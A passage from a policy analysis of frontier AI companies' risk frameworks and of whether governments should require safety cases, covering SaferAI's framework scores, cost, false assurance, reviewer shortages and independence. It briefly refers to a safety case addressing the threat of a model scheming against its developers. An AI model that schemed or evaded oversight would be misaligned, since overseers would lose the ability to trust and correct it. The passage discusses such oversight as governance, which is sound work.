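The American laws rely heavily on companies' frameworks, so the promises in them matter. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

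The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing the companies with current practice is fairer. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where that company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Companies also have the least excuse for low scores on governance, because they can copy internal audits and risk officers from banks without any new research on AI.

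Several of the weaknesses would make it hard to write a safety case. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a safety case's goal is "acceptable risk", nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient until the company defines what it would accept. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, so their hazard lists would probably be incomplete.

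The frameworks were often vague about who makes decisions, and most did not make clear who could veto them. OpenAI's later guidelines address the veto question for training runs. Some companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Some had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written frameworks, and a company might be more or less careful in practice. The scores also date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and companies have revised their documents since. The scores still show how much room a law leaves when it requires a framework but does little to define how specific the framework must be.

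### Should governments require safety cases?

The main argument for a requirement is that writing out the reasoning exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a list of documents, such as Anthropic's unstated assumption about which traffic its classifiers covered. Buhl and colleagues also argue that the method is flexible. A rule that requires an argument can stay the same while the developer changes the evidence, whereas a rule that names particular tests goes out of date when models saturate them, as they did with many of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. Buhl and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to write safety cases, support independent reviewers, and consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation.

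A company that writes safety cases voluntarily can stop when the conclusion becomes awkward. The NHS focus groups thought voluntary compliance would be insufficient for health software, and frontier developers face much greater commercial pressure.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by a House of Commons committee in Britain, makes recommendations on evidence before release and on independent verification. A rule needs both, because a developer can submit evidence that nobody examines, and an independent reviewer who starts after the release can't prevent the first harm.

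Cost is the most common objection. Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?* reports that the documents for one health product commonly exceed 30,000 words. Safehand sells help with writing them, so it has an interest in making the work sound daunting, but even half that length would be a burden for a small company with a simple app. The objection is much weaker for frontier developers. The Nimrod's safety case cost more than £400,000. If a case for a frontier model cost ten times as much, it would be only about 1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. Delay could cost a developer more than the writing does, especially if it has to wait for approval while a competitor releases a model.

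False assurance is a more serious problem, since a bad safety case can make people less careful, as the Nimrod's did. A legal requirement could make this worse by rewarding companies for writing a document that satisfies the regulator. The requirement could also make companies less candid, as fear of liability did with SMIRK's industrial partners. A developer that could be fined over its safety case would probably have its lawyers edit the list of defeaters.

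If a law required "a safety case" without defining the term, a company could comply by retitling its existing system card. To prevent this, the law would need to require that a safety case include at least a goal with a stated limit on risk, evidence for each claim, the known defeaters and the events that would require a revision.

The shortage of qualified reviewers is the hardest problem to solve with a better law. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months and covered one threat from one model. If the 12 companies in SaferAI's study each released three models a year and wrote a separate case for each of four threats per model, reviewing the resulting 144 cases at the same pace would take about 48 people working full time. That isn't many for a government, but they would need to understand both safety engineering and frontier models, and the developers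 are trying to hire the same people.

England's health service has more safety assessment work than its staff can do. NHS England reports that organisations have trained thousands of clinical safety officers since the standards began, but most of the tools in the survey still had no safety case on record. The average hospital trust had 107 tools. One officer spending a week on each would need about two years to assess them all, and many of the products would have changed by then.

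Reviewers also need to be independent of the companies they review. Developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators and set the terms, as Anthropic did with METR. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether that approach will create meaningful oversight. A regulator could choose the reviewers and charge the developer for their time, which would address independence and cost but not the shortage of reviewers.

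A government that wanted to start soon could require safety cases only from a handful of the largest developers, and only for their most dangerous capabilities. Reviewers could examine a few cases thoroughly each year instead of skimming all of them, without telling developers in advance which cases they would choose. Developers would then have to prepare every case as if it would be examined. The unexamined cases could still be wrong, so this would be a poor substitute for full review where one failure could be catastrophic, but a government could plausibly find enough reviewers to do it.
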